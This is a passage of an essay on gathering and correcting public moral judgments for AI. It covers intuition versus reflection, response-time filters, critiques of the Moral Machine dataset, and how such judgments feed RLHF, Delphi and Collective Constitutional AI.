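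However, the finding depends on the model. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object that the model doesn't account for mistakes. If someone means to follow a norm but picks the wrong answer, the model counts them as less sensitive to norms. Thinking about reasons might therefore have raised N just by making people more careful. But more care should also have raised C, which didn't rise consistently. Alternatively, people asked for reasons may give whichever reason is easiest to state, and "you shouldn't lie" is easier to state than a view about how much good would justify a lie.

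The choice of dilemmas also affects whether reflection seems to make people more utilitarian or more deontological. For *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement*, researchers asked 18 people which answers seemed intuitive in nine dilemmas from Greene's research. In three dilemmas neither answer seemed intuitive, and in one the utilitarian answer clearly did. In everyday life, most people's first thought is that a white lie is fine, and they may need to reflect before they see anything wrong with it. A researcher who studied only white lies could conclude that reflection makes people deontological.

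### Is the later verdict better?

Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer think quick reactions deserve less trust in unfamiliar cases. Singer points out that for most of human history people could only kill each other at close range. That would explain why shoving someone to their death horrifies us and flipping a switch doesn't, but it gives us no reason to think the difference matters morally. Greene compares quick reactions to a camera's automatic settings, which work well in the conditions they were designed for. Evolution, culture and personal experience have shaped our reactions to familiar problems, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if those reactions also gave the right answers to new ones.

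The psychologist Fiery Cushman describes a mechanism that could produce such errors. *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement* explains that he distinguishes two systems for valuing actions. One works out an action's consequences and values the action accordingly. The other values an action without working out its consequences, based on how similar actions have turned out. Shoving people nearly always turns out badly, so the thought of it feels wrong even in a story where it would save five lives.

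Kidney allocation is unfamiliar in this sense. Hardly any survey respondents have chosen between two patients, and their warmer feelings towards healthy-looking people arose for reasons unrelated to rationing organs. On Greene's view, someone who immediately feels that the slimmer patient should get the kidney has no reason to trust that feeling until they have thought about it.

The philosopher Peter Railton defends intuition by arguing that it draws on what people continually learn from experience about what others want, intend and are likely to do, rather than being a set of fixed reflexes. For example, a transplant coordinator might feel uneasy about a man offering a kidney to his brother, even though she can't say why and every item on her checklist is in order. She may have noticed that he looks at his father before answering each question. If she had to decide only on reasons she could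 state, she would approve the donation and miss that his family had pressured him into it.

May and Kumar (2018), in *Moral Reasoning and Emotion*, give further grounds for taking quick judgments seriously. People condemn a woman who puts sugar in a colleague's coffee believing it is arsenic, even though nobody is harmed. To do so, they must work out what she believed and intended, which takes them little conscious effort. Someone's inability to defend a judgment also doesn't show that it was baseless. People who condemn a family for eating its dead pet often struggle to explain why when an experimenter insists that the act was harmless. But they may have assumed that eating the pet would distress the family, which is a sensible assumption about pet owners.

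Deliberation can also make a judgment worse by helping people excuse themselves. May and Kumar describe experiments in which participants assigned a desirable task to themselves or to a stranger. Those who flipped a coin in private still gave themselves the task about 90% of the time. They then gave their choice a higher moral rating than people who took the task without flipping a coin gave theirs. May and Kumar think this reasoning was largely unconscious, so the result isn't evidence against slow thought alone. But more time may not help someone who uses it to look for an excuse.

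Both sides could agree that an intuition is more trustworthy if the person acquired it in similar situations and found out when it was wrong. A nephrologist's hunch that a patient won't take his medication may meet this condition, because she eventually sees which patients do. Nobody similarly finds out whether parents should get priority over childless patients. But nobody finds out which moral arguments led to the right answer either. So Greene's argument is a good reason to be less confident in quick reactions to new problems, but it doesn't show that slow judgments are reliable.

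Reflection can be tested by whether it reduces influences that respondents themselves reject, such as the order of the questions. This is fairer than judging it by whether it leads to the verdicts one already favours, a kind of circularity Rawls avoided when he refused to select competent judges by their conclusions. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, neither reflection nor expertise in philosophy reduced such influences. In experiments by Kneer and colleagues, encouraging people to reflect often left their verdicts unchanged.

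These results count against general advice to think harder, but not against asking people to do something specific, such as comparing two similar cases side by side, which did make verdicts more consistent.

### Why response time is a poor filter

Survey software records how long each answer takes, but researchers can't reliably use those times to pick out reflective answers. Very fast answers may be careless, as the section on screening explained. Once someone has taken long enough to read the question, though, response time is a poor guide to how well they have thought about it.

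People may answer a dilemma quickly because they find it easy, or slowly because they are weighing it carefully or can't decide. Those who can't decide also tend to change their answers when asked again. *Use of a Rasch model to predict response times* uses a method from educational testing to separate these influences. It gives each person a score for how readily they give utilitarian answers, and each dilemma a score for how hard it is to give one. A person is equally likely to give either answer when the two scores are equal, and across five datasets, that was when people took longest to respond.

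Utilitarian answers often take longer, which had seemed to support Greene, but people also tend to be slow when they give an answer that is unusual for them. A later analysis of 26 experiments estimated how long each kind of answer takes when both are equally likely. The difference was close to zero, and probably no more than about 4% either way. People who leaned towards utilitarian answers were slightly slower whichever answer they gave. Designers who gave slow answers more weight would therefore slightly favour those people's moral views, even on questions those people had thought about no harder than anyone else.

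Suppose 100 people choose between two kidney patients, A and B. Sixty have a clear view and answer in about five seconds, and 54 of them choose A. The other 40 are torn, take about 15 seconds, and split evenly. Altogether, 74% choose A. Keeping only the slow answers lowers support for A to 50%, and keeping only the fast ones raises it to 90%. These shifts come only from changing the mix of people who found the case easy and people who found it hard, since nobody was careless or changed their mind by thinking.

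Response times are even harder to interpret when questions are repeated. *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices* reports that people answered moral dilemmas faster in a second session than in the first, and also rated the sacrifices as less acceptable. A quick answer in the second session may rest on more total thought than a slow answer in the first. In a survey that repeats the same pair many times, as Boerstler and colleagues' did, giving slow answers more weight would often favour people's earliest and least practised answers.

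Researchers could instead ask people how they decided. *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)*, published in 2026, develops questions about how far people relied on intuition and on deliberation. The scale measures the two separately because someone might rely heavily on both. People don't always know what influenced them, so their answers need checking too, but they are directly about how people decided, while response time is only indirect evidence of it.

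### Recording both answers

Since neither quick nor slow verdicts are reliably better, survey designers have good reason to collect both. *Reasoning about climate change* gives instructions that a moral survey could adapt. Participants enter the first answer that comes to mind, then see the same item again and take as long as they like to give a final answer. In a survey about which patient should get a kidney, respondents could use the second round to write down the strongest reason for choosing the other patient. They would then have to consider an opposing view without researchers supplying one.

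Some answers will change just because people are inconsistent. At the average rate of inconsistency, about 24% of answers to the kidney pair from the opening example would differ between the rounds. So if 30% differed, reflection might account for only six percentage points. To measure the effect of reflection, researchers need a comparison group that answers twice with an unrelated task in between.

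When a respondent's answer changes, researchers should ask why it changed and which answer the respondent now endorses. A respondent might first choose the younger of two patients, then notice that the older one has waited seven years and switch, saying that waiting should count for more. There is a strong case for using the second answer, because the respondent can point to something they had overlooked and endorses the change. If another respondent makes the same switch but can't explain it, researchers have no particular reason to prefer the second answer. The coordinator's unease shows that an unexplained first answer can still be worth keeping, particularly when the respondent has relevant experience.

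If the respondent can't choose between the two verdicts, the designer should keep both. A system that advises a surgeon could then report that people tend to favour one patient at first and the other after thinking about it, and why. This would be more useful than a single confident prediction, because the surgeon could check whether those reasons apply to the patients on the list.

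## Correcting the Moral Machine data

Most of the corrections described so far come from studies of a few hundred or a few thousand people. The Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a driverless car should kill when it can't avoid a crash, has collected far more raw judgments. Critics have proposed several corrections to its data, and the site's creators have answered some of them, so we can compare how different corrections affect the same results.

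### Thirteen crashes

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) reports 39.6 million decisions that about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made on the Moral Machine website between June 2016 and December 2017. In one scenario, a car's brakes fail as two elderly men and an elderly woman cross the road against the signal. The car can either stay on course and kill them or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside it. Visitors see a picture of each outcome and click on the one they prefer.

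A session has 13 crashes. Two are about each of six features (species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status), and one is entirely random. The software also varies whether the car has to swerve to spare a group, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. That gives nine preferences to estimate. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list the effect sizes, from which we can work out how often users spared the favoured group:

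| Preference for sparing | Effect size | Share of decisions that spared this group |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5% |
| Younger over older people | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| People crossing legally over illegally | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| People of higher over lower status | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Fitter over less fit people | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
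| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Whoever survives if the car stays on course | 0.06 | 53% |

### What an effect size of 0.49 means

For age, the calculation is:

**effect size = share of younger groups spared − share of older groups spared**

In each of these crashes, exactly one of two groups survives, the younger or the older, so their survival rates add up to 100%. An effect of 0.49 means that users spared the younger group 74.5% of the time and the older group 25.5% of the time, averaged over everything else that varied.

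The result depends on which crashes the researchers include. The site later added some crashes between groups of the same type. Awad and colleagues left these out of the main results because they expected that giving them equal weight would halve five of the effects. The status effect compares only homeless people with executives, so it is narrower than its name suggests.

An effect size doesn't show how many people hold a preference. An effect of 0.49 could come from users who all spare the younger group about three times out of four. It could also come from 49% of users who always spare the younger group and 51% who ignore age completely. A designer might build very different cars for these two populations.

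### Attention, order and comprehension

The main analysis excluded only decisions that took more than 30 minutes, less than 0.1% of the total. Awad and colleagues report no attention check and no minimum time. There were about 26 million possible crashes, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice, and the data can't show whether people would give the same answer again.

How often users spared pets gives a rough upper limit on random clicking. Random clickers would spare the pets half the time, and users spared them in 21% of decisions, so at most 42% of decisions were random. The true figure is probably much lower, since some people spare a dog because it is crossing legally, because they like dogs, or as a joke. Random clicks shrink all nine effects in the same proportion, so they don't change the ranking, but they could make attentive users' preferences look weaker than they are. At the 42%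 limit, the age effect among attentive users would be about 0.84 instead of 0.49.

The checks on order were better. Awad and colleagues varied the order of the crashes and the side of the screen on which each outcome appeared, and found that neither made much difference to the estimates. Furey and Hill (2020) are mistaken when they complain, in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, that the project doesn't control for order.

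The complaint about unclear pictures is fairer. One figure carries a medical symbol, which could mark a doctor or a patient. When one author asked relatives to try the site, they interpreted the symbol differently and reached different judgments about what the car should do.

Users could click a button to read a description of the victims. Those who did showed larger effects than those who relied on the pictures, but every preference pointed the same way, and the ranking changed in only one place. So clarifying the pictures would probably strengthen the nine preferences. We can't be sure how much of the difference comes from clarity, since people who choose to read a description may also be more careful. Showing the description to a random half of users would isolate the effect of clarity.

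Mistaking doctors for patients probably has little effect on the main estimates. Awad and colleagues left doctors out of the status calculation, and in the crashes that tested for a preference by sex, they matched each female doctor with a male one, so a user who mistook both for patients would still be comparing a woman with a man. The confusion matters more for the separate ranking of individual characters by how often users spared them.

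Furey and Hill's larger objection is that the site leaves out cases that would change people's minds about saving the most lives. For example, a car that can't stop might have to hit either a passenger wearing a seatbelt or one who isn't. A car that minimised deaths would hit the person with the seatbelt, who is more likely to survive, but this seems to punish people for being careful. Most people also think you may refuse to divert a trolley from five strangers onto your own four children. Reweighting or filtering the data can't correct for cases that nobody saw. The data support "save more lives" only for crashes involving only strangers, where the car's designers know for certain who will die.

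### Reweighting the visitors

The site's users were volunteers who had heard about it, often because it had gone viral. About 590,000 of them supplied usable demographic information, and only 27% of that group were women. Most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

Reweighting can partly correct for this. For instance, researchers would count each woman's answers about 1.85 times to make women half the sample. Awad and colleagues reweighted their American respondents to match the US population in sex, age, income and education. Eight of the nine preferences kept their direction and rank. The exception was the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers, which was already the second weakest.

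This is reassuring about the features they measured. But people who enjoy judging who should die in hypothetical car crashes may differ from others of the same age, sex, income and education, and reweighting can't remove that difference. Awad and colleagues reply that their users resemble the people most likely to buy driverless cars early. But the cars also endanger people who don't buy them, which weakens this defence.

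A worldwide average also needs a decision about how much each country counts. One country supplied almost a fifth of all users. When Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their answers, they found three clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The preference for the young was much weaker here.
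- The Southern cluster contains Latin America and some places with French influence. People here showed a stronger preference for sparing the young, women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets.

Savulescu and colleagues point out that the three strongest preferences worldwide aren't the strongest everywhere. In the Eastern cluster, the preference for people crossing legally was stronger than the preference for the young. In the Southern cluster, the preference for high-status people was nearly as strong as the preference for the young. Weighting countries by population instead of by number of visitors could therefore change the size of some effects a lot. Averaging the clusters may also produce a policy that suits none of them.

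Some of the differences between countries may need correcting. People in more unequal countries more strongly favoured sparing high-status characters. Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may shape people's moral preferences, or that egalitarian norms may affect both how much inequality a country tolerates and how its people answer. If the first explanation is right, a designer who followed local preferences would also be deferring to the effects of local inequality.

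### Allowing people to choose equal treatment

Moral Machine users had to spare one group or the other and couldn't say that a feature shouldn't count. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether this forced choice makes people appear to have preferences they don't hold.

The study's US and UK samples roughly matched the population. About a fifth of the participants were excluded for failing attention checks, which left 2,352. One group chose between two policies for a self-driving car, such as killing elderly people to save children or the reverse. The other group could also choose to treat the lives of both equally. In the first group, 96.1% wanted the car to save children. In the second, 22.2% did, and 77.3% chose equal treatment. When the choice was between men and women, 87.7% of the first group saved women, but 97.9% of the second wanted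 equal treatment.

The results for sex show that the two methods can give very different figures for the same view. Bigman and Gray describe their forced choices as closely matching the original Moral Machine results, but the figure for sparing women was 87.7% in their study and only 56% in the Moral Machine. Both figures could come from people who barely care about the victims' sex. Such people would use sex to break the tie when it is the only difference, but in a Moral Machine crash other things also vary, such as who is crossing legally, and these would usually decide their choice.

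In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad and colleagues argue that the wording makes equal treatment sound more attractive, because the first two options mention killing and it doesn't. They say it could just as accurately be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection. In a further experiment with 843 Americans, they worded the third option as deciding whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points for half of the questions, but 61.1% still chose it for age, 84.7% for status, 88.8% for fitness and 92.6% for sex.

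So the wording exaggerated the result but didn't create it. The more neutral version is the better guide, though the participants came from MTurk, which has the problems described earlier.

Awad and colleagues also argue that anyone who thought age shouldn't count could have ignored it when choosing, and that if millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared. The arithmetic is wrong, because an effect of 0.49 could occur even if 51% of users, well over a million people, ignored age.

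We can use Bigman and Gray's neutrally worded experiment to estimate the effects we would expect in the Moral Machine data. Suppose everyone who chose equal treatment in the experiment had ignored the feature on the Moral Machine site, and everyone else had always followed their preference. The age effect would then be about 0.39, fairly close to the actual 0.49. So a strong average preference for the young is compatible with most people wanting cars to ignore age. The status effect would be at most 0.15, but it was actually 0.35. This comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that users favoured executives over homeless people much more than they would defend.

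The site's own data support the same conclusion. After judging 13 crashes, users could adjust nine sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, more lives, younger lives and people crossing legally remained strong. Equal treatment was the most common answer for sex, fitness, passengers and staying on course, where the original preferences were weak, and also for status. Awad and colleagues conclude that the original choices may show a bias against low-status victims, and that users would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it.

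These users favoured executives when they chose but rejected status when asked about it in general. Under the rule from the section on bias, researchers remove a feature that a person uses but rejects, so they would remove status for anyone who did both.

The slider result for age is harder to interpret. Each slider began near the position that the user's own choices implied, so someone who had repeatedly spared children had to contradict those choices to reach the midpoint. Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may have been reluctant to do this. Starting the sliders at random positions would be an easy improvement.

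"Equal treatment" is also ambiguous. Paulo and colleagues distinguish ignoring personal features from choosing at random. If a car must hit either a group of five or one person, choosing at random would kill three people on average, compared with one if it always saved the five. Someone could also choose equal treatment because they think every life counts the same, and then conclude that the car should save the five. This may explain why 39.7% chose equal treatment when the groups differed in size in the first experiment. With the more neutral wording, that fell to 17.9%, and 81.6% wanted to save more lives.

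### Removing personal features

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took the simpler approach of forbidding programmers to distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition when a crash is unavoidable. Its rules also put human life ahead of animal life.

To apply this to the Moral Machine data, a designer would estimate all nine preferences and then set the weights for age, sex, fitness and status to zero. The preferences for humans, more lives, legal crossing, pedestrians and staying on course would remain.

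In the crash with the elderly pedestrians, removing age takes away a strong reason to save the passengers, one of whom is a boy. But the pedestrians are crossing illegally, and the car would have to swerve to save them. All that remains in their favour is the weak preference for saving pedestrians over passengers, so a model of the average user would probably still save the passengers.

The commission's other rules make this less clear. Under one, people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who aren't involved. The passengers were presumably using the car by choice, so this rule seems to favour the pedestrians, but pedestrians who cross against the signal may have helped to create the risk. The commission's position on numbers is also hard to follow. It allows programming that reduces the number of injuries, but forbids offsetting victims against one another.

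Removing personal features discards even carefully considered preferences, such as the belief that children should come first, so it isn't a correction for inattention or ignorance. But many people would accept the removal. In another of Bigman and Gray's experiments, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives at stake, and the other also considered personal features. The car that ignored personal features was chosen by 89.9% of participants. However, they had only these two options, so they couldn't choose a car that protected children but ignored social status.

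The German rule therefore passes the endorsement test fairly well for sex, fitness and status, but less well for age. Around 39% of people still wanted to save the young even when they could choose a neutrally worded option for equal treatment, and the slider responses suggest even more support for saving the young. Awad and colleagues warn that policymakers who give children no special protection should expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

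### Laundering preferences and looking for coherence

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane propose a fuller procedure called Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice. It adapts Rawls's method for use by a whole society and has two main stages.

The first step is to screen, or "launder", the public's preferences. Researchers should check that answers don't depend on order, wording or passing moods, that people understood the question and had time to reflect, and that the sample represents the population. They should also compare what people say with what they do. In surveys, for instance, fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do. When researchers can observe behaviour only on a small scale, Savulescu and colleagues suggest using those observations to correct the larger survey.

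At the second stage, policymakers, experts and members of the public test the laundered preferences against competing moral theories and existing guidelines. Each serious theory that supports a preference strengthens the case for it. Savulescu and colleagues give weight to this agreement because more people can accept a policy that follows from several theories, and because such a policy is safer when nobody knows which theory is true.

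Deliberators leave the moral theories unchanged, unlike in ordinary reflective equilibrium, because they aim to settle one policy rather than find the right theory. They discard a preference, however popular, if all or most reasonable theories reject it. Savulescu and colleagues offer no set method for handling preferences that some theories support and others oppose, though they suggest giving more weight to theories that better reflect public views.

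They apply this to three preferences from the Moral Machine and to the preference for saving non-disabled people, which comes from other research. The three theories are utilitarianism, a simplified contractualism based on what people would choose behind the veil of ignorance, and Kantian ethics, under which nobody's rights may be traded for other people's benefit.

| Preference | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Kantian ethics | Outcome |
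|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more lives | Supports | Supports | Opposes, on a strict reading | Keep |
| Save women | Opposes | Opposes | Opposes | Discard |
| Save the young | Supports | Supports for large differences in age | Opposes | Perhaps count large differences only |
| Save non-disabled people | Depends on how disability affects well-being | May support for very severe disability | Opposes | Needs more research and deliberation |

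The other two theories and public opinion outweigh the Kantian view on whether the number of lives saved should matter. The philosopher John Taurek argued that someone who can rescue either one person or five should toss a coin, so that everyone has the same chance. In a study that Savulescu and colleagues cite, participants imagined choosing which infants to save in intensive care, and only two of 109 wanted to toss a coin between saving one and saving five.

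The compromise on age comes from the same study. Most participants favoured the infant who would live longer when the difference was large, but tended to toss a coin when it was small, such as 40 years against 41. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that a car might save a 10-year-old rather than an 80-year-old, but choose at random between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old. A single effect size for age can't show a threshold like this, so designers would have to ask people about it directly.

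The three theories give weaker grounds for rejecting the preference for women than the table suggests. As with excluding ex-offenders from kidney transplants, the veil of ignorance doesn't settle the question for people who care only about their own odds of survival, which are 50% whether the car always saves women or tosses a coin. To reject the preference, a contractualist needs a further idea, such as that each person should have an equal chance once we know who they are. I think that idea is right, but it comes from the theory, not the data. A later section covers how far the theories determine the outcome.

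### Are the raw data already robust?

Savulescu and colleagues think the Moral Machine data largely pass the laundering stage. They describe the answers as "something close enough to their considered judgments" and give four main reasons.

The Moral Machine dataset is large enough for researchers to examine small groups separately, but its size doesn't make the volunteers resemble people who didn't take part. This weakens the claim that the dataset's size eases concern about self-selection.

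They also note that demographic differences barely affected the answers, giving the example that women's preference for sparing women was only 0.06% stronger than men's. Awad and colleagues give that figure, but it is probably a mistake for six percentage points. A difference of 0.06% would be smaller than the standard error they report for the age effect in the whole dataset, so they could hardly have detected it among the fifth of users who completed the survey. The conclusion still holds with the larger figure, because raising the share of women from 27% to 50% would increase the share of decisions that spared women by only about 1.4 points.

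Their evidence against framing effects is weaker. They say that people who saw only text and people who saw only pictures gave the same answers, but everyone saw the pictures. Some people also chose to read the text, and those people showed larger effects. Even identical answers would have shown only that the results don't depend on the pictures, not what happens when the question mentions killing instead of saving, or when people can choose equal treatment. Bigman and Gray changed both and got very different answers.

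Finally, Savulescu and colleagues argue that people act on some of these preferences in real life, for example when doctors consider age in allocating organs. This gives some support to the preferences about age and numbers, but behaviour fits stated preferences less well when people's own safety is at stake. In an earlier study by the Moral Machine team, 76% of participants said cars should save the most lives. Yet when they rated how likely they were to buy different cars, from 1 to 100, the median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and 50 for one that protected them and their families. Moral Machine users slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers, but they were not asked to imagine sitting in the car.

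The raw data therefore don't meet the procedure's own standards for the second stage. They are robust to order and to the demographic differences the researchers measured. But nobody encouraged users to reflect, and the results for age and status change when people can say that a feature shouldn't count.

### Whether any correction is enough

The philosopher John Harris thinks better data wouldn't help. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), he attributes a four-step argument to the Moral Machine project: researchers find out what the public prefers, claim that the public therefore accepts self-driving cars, treat this acceptance as moral permission, and conclude that the cars may kill people outside the vehicle to save those inside. He rejects every step. Paulo and colleagues report that he compares the project to settling whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer.

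Harris also cites an English case from 1884, in which the court rejected necessity as a defence to murder for two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten their cabin boy to survive. He argues that if a court won't excuse desperate people for killing an innocent person, a survey can't authorise a manufacturer to plan such killings in advance. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin also reject using the data for policy in their 2019 letter to *Nature*, *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*.

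Paulo and colleagues answer that laws can change and can be immoral, so a preference isn't wrong just because it conflicts with the law. They also distinguish judging people in an emergency from writing rules for crashes that will happen regularly. Someone has to decide what the cars will do, and the fact that nobody chose the victims doesn't excuse a rule that leaves more people dead. They add that moral philosophers haven't shown that their own intuitions are more reliable than other people's.

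Harris is right that a majority can't give permission on behalf of the person the car kills. This counts against programming cars directly from the survey results, however well researchers have corrected them, but it doesn't show that the results are useless to people who have to write the rules anyway. The last step of his argument also fits the data badly, since users slightly favoured sparing people outside the car.

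In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, members of the Moral Machine team say that nobody should translate the preferences directly into policy or hand them to engineers. They would use the data only to warn policymakers about unpopular decisions and perhaps to break ties when experts disagree, as the German commission seems to have done on whether to save more lives over fewer. They also recommend that governments survey representative samples of their own citizens.

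This is a sensible role, but researchers connected with the project have been more ambitious. Furey and Hill quote a 2017 paper in which members of the team trained an algorithm on the choices of 1.3 million Moral Machine users. The algorithm models people's preferences and combines them to pick an outcome when a new dilemma arises. The researchers wrote that this system can arguably make credible decisions. A policymaker can ignore users' preference for executives over homeless people, but an algorithm trained on their choices will act on that preference unless someone removes it first.

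### What remains of the nine preferences

The table below counts a preference as failing the equal-treatment and slider tests if equality was the most common answer. Reading the descriptions reversed none of the preferences, so the table omits that check. It also has no columns for inattention, repeated answers or factual mistakes, because the main experiment didn't test for them.

| Preference for sparing | Reweighting US users | Equal-treatment option | Sliders | German rules | Coherence with several theories |
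|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Survives | Not tested | Survives | Survives | Not assessed |
| More lives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Permitted, but the rules conflict | Survives |
| Younger people | Survives | Fails | Survives, but the starting positions may have helped | Fails | Perhaps for large differences |
| People crossing legally | Survives | Fails with the original wording; 53% support with the neutral one | Survives | Unclear | Not assessed |
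| People of higher status | Survives | Fails | Fails | Fails | Not assessed |
| Fitter people | Survives | Fails | Fails | Fails | Not assessed |
| Women | Survives | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Pedestrians | Direction or rank changes | Fails with the original wording | Fails | Partly supported | Not assessed |
| Whoever survives if the car stays on course | Survives | Fails with the original wording | Fails | Partly supported | Unsettled; may be a bias towards inaction |

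## Collecting refined judgments for language models

The Moral Machine's critics could only correct answers that people had already given. Developers collecting moral judgments for a language model can also change the collection method, for example by interviewing people about their reasons or letting them vote on each other's views.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) describes two common ways of getting human judgments into a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to write responses that the second model scores highly. In constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to compare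 responses.

In RLHF, as in a survey, collecting more choices doesn't remove a prejudice that most raters share. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a constitution more easily than the choices of crowdworkers. Corrections to a constitution are also easier to check, because anyone can compare the principles before and after researchers edited them.

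### Delphi

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, takes a short description of an act and outputs a moral verdict. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments about everyday situations, taken from five existing datasets (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Its verdicts depend partly on context. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as OK, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

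Jiang and colleagues took their framework from Rawls. By their account, he proposed "crowdsourcing moral opinions of a wide variety of people" in 1951 and later added constraints from theory, which can overrule popular beliefs that conflict with justice. They present Delphi as a first step that covers the crowdsourcing part. But Rawls wanted only the considered judgments of competent judges, so Delphi started with less refined judgments than he did, which left more errors for the constraints to correct.

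Delphi matched the crowd's verdict on 92.8% of examples it hadn't seen, compared with 60.2% for the language model GPT-3. Because this score measures agreement with the crowd, it can't show whether a correction has improved Delphi's verdicts. If 5% of the crowd's verdicts came from prejudice and the researchers removed its influence from Delphi's verdicts, Delphi's score could fall by five points.

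According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors to the website easily got Delphi to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. The site added a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards users had to accept terms before asking anything. Few crowdworkers can have endorsed genocide, so some of these verdicts probably came from how Delphi generalised to unfamiliar wording, which correcting the crowd's judgments wouldn't have prevented.

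The researchers also tested Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and tried to make it less biased. Many people would accept the declaration as a standard, but it was the researchers who chose it, not the people whose judgments they used.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive, meaning that it reports what people think, when its verdicts tell users what they ought to do. This objection seems right, because "It's wrong" is a different claim from "most of our crowdworkers would call this wrong", and Delphi could have given the second answer. The distinction matters more now that people ask chatbots for advice. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) begin their restatement of the project, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, by noting that millions of users already rely on AI systems to help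 them make decisions.

### A constitution from public votes

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked the public to help write a constitution. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They invited only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had produced a lot of spam. They doubted the filter would bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, but hearing of ChatGPT is a much weaker condition than reading about AI and discussing it.

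Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on rules for a chatbot, and could then propose their own. The researchers supplied 21 rules to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, and the researchers reduced these in several ways:

| What the researchers did | Grounds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removed statements in moderation, leaving 275 | Duplicate, nonsensical, hateful or offensive, irrelevant, or too badly phrased to understand | "The AI should report illegal activity" |
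| Left statements out after the vote | Too few people agreed | "AI should have emotion" |
| Left statements out after the vote | Opinion groups disagreed | Putting the common good above individual rights, and putting individual liberty above collective welfare |
| Merged statements | They seemed to express the same idea | "Always stick with facts" and "state only proven facts" became a rule to favour facts over opinion |

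Moderation removed about three quarters of the statements. Huang and colleagues list the grounds for removal but not how many statements were removed on each, so we can't tell whether moderation was mostly routine cleanup or discarded many unpopular views. Removing hateful statements is easy to defend, but it replaces the participants' verdict with the moderators', even though the participants might well have voted those statements down anyway.

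The rule about reporting crimes was excluded because a chatbot couldn't report anything, and no change to its constitution would give it that ability. This was a reasonable technical reason in 2023. But the person who proposed the rule had a moral view about what an AI should do, and that view becomes relevant again once a model can send emails.

Merging similar statements stops an idea from counting several times just because several people thought of it, but it can also change the idea. For example, an AI that may state only proven facts has to stay silent about much that an AI favouring facts over opinion could discuss. Three researchers merged the statements independently and settled their differences by consensus, but participants had voted only on the originals. Showing the edited list to new participants, as in the kidney proposal, would have been a useful check.

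### How much agreement is enough?

To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used an algorithm to sort participants into groups that voted alike. It found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement's score was:

**group-aware consensus = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees**

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, because Anthropic's constitution contained 95 and a similar length made training more likely to work. The cut-off was therefore 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each. If 86% of each group agreed, the statement scored 0.74 and was included. If everyone in the larger group agreed but only 70% of the smaller one, it scored 0.70 and was left out, despite about 89% support overall.

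*Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls this process a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right. The formula gives the smaller group considerable power to block a statement. But it gives no such power to a minority too small or scattered to form its own group. If 3% of participants strongly object to a rule that everyone else likes, they barely affect its score.

The formula also selects for agreement, which isn't the same as good judgment. The final constitution has 75 principles, including "Choose the response that has the most good qualities." Almost anyone can agree to that, and it gives a model very little guidance. The constitution leaves out the dispute between individual liberty and the common good, on which guidance would have been useful. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve.

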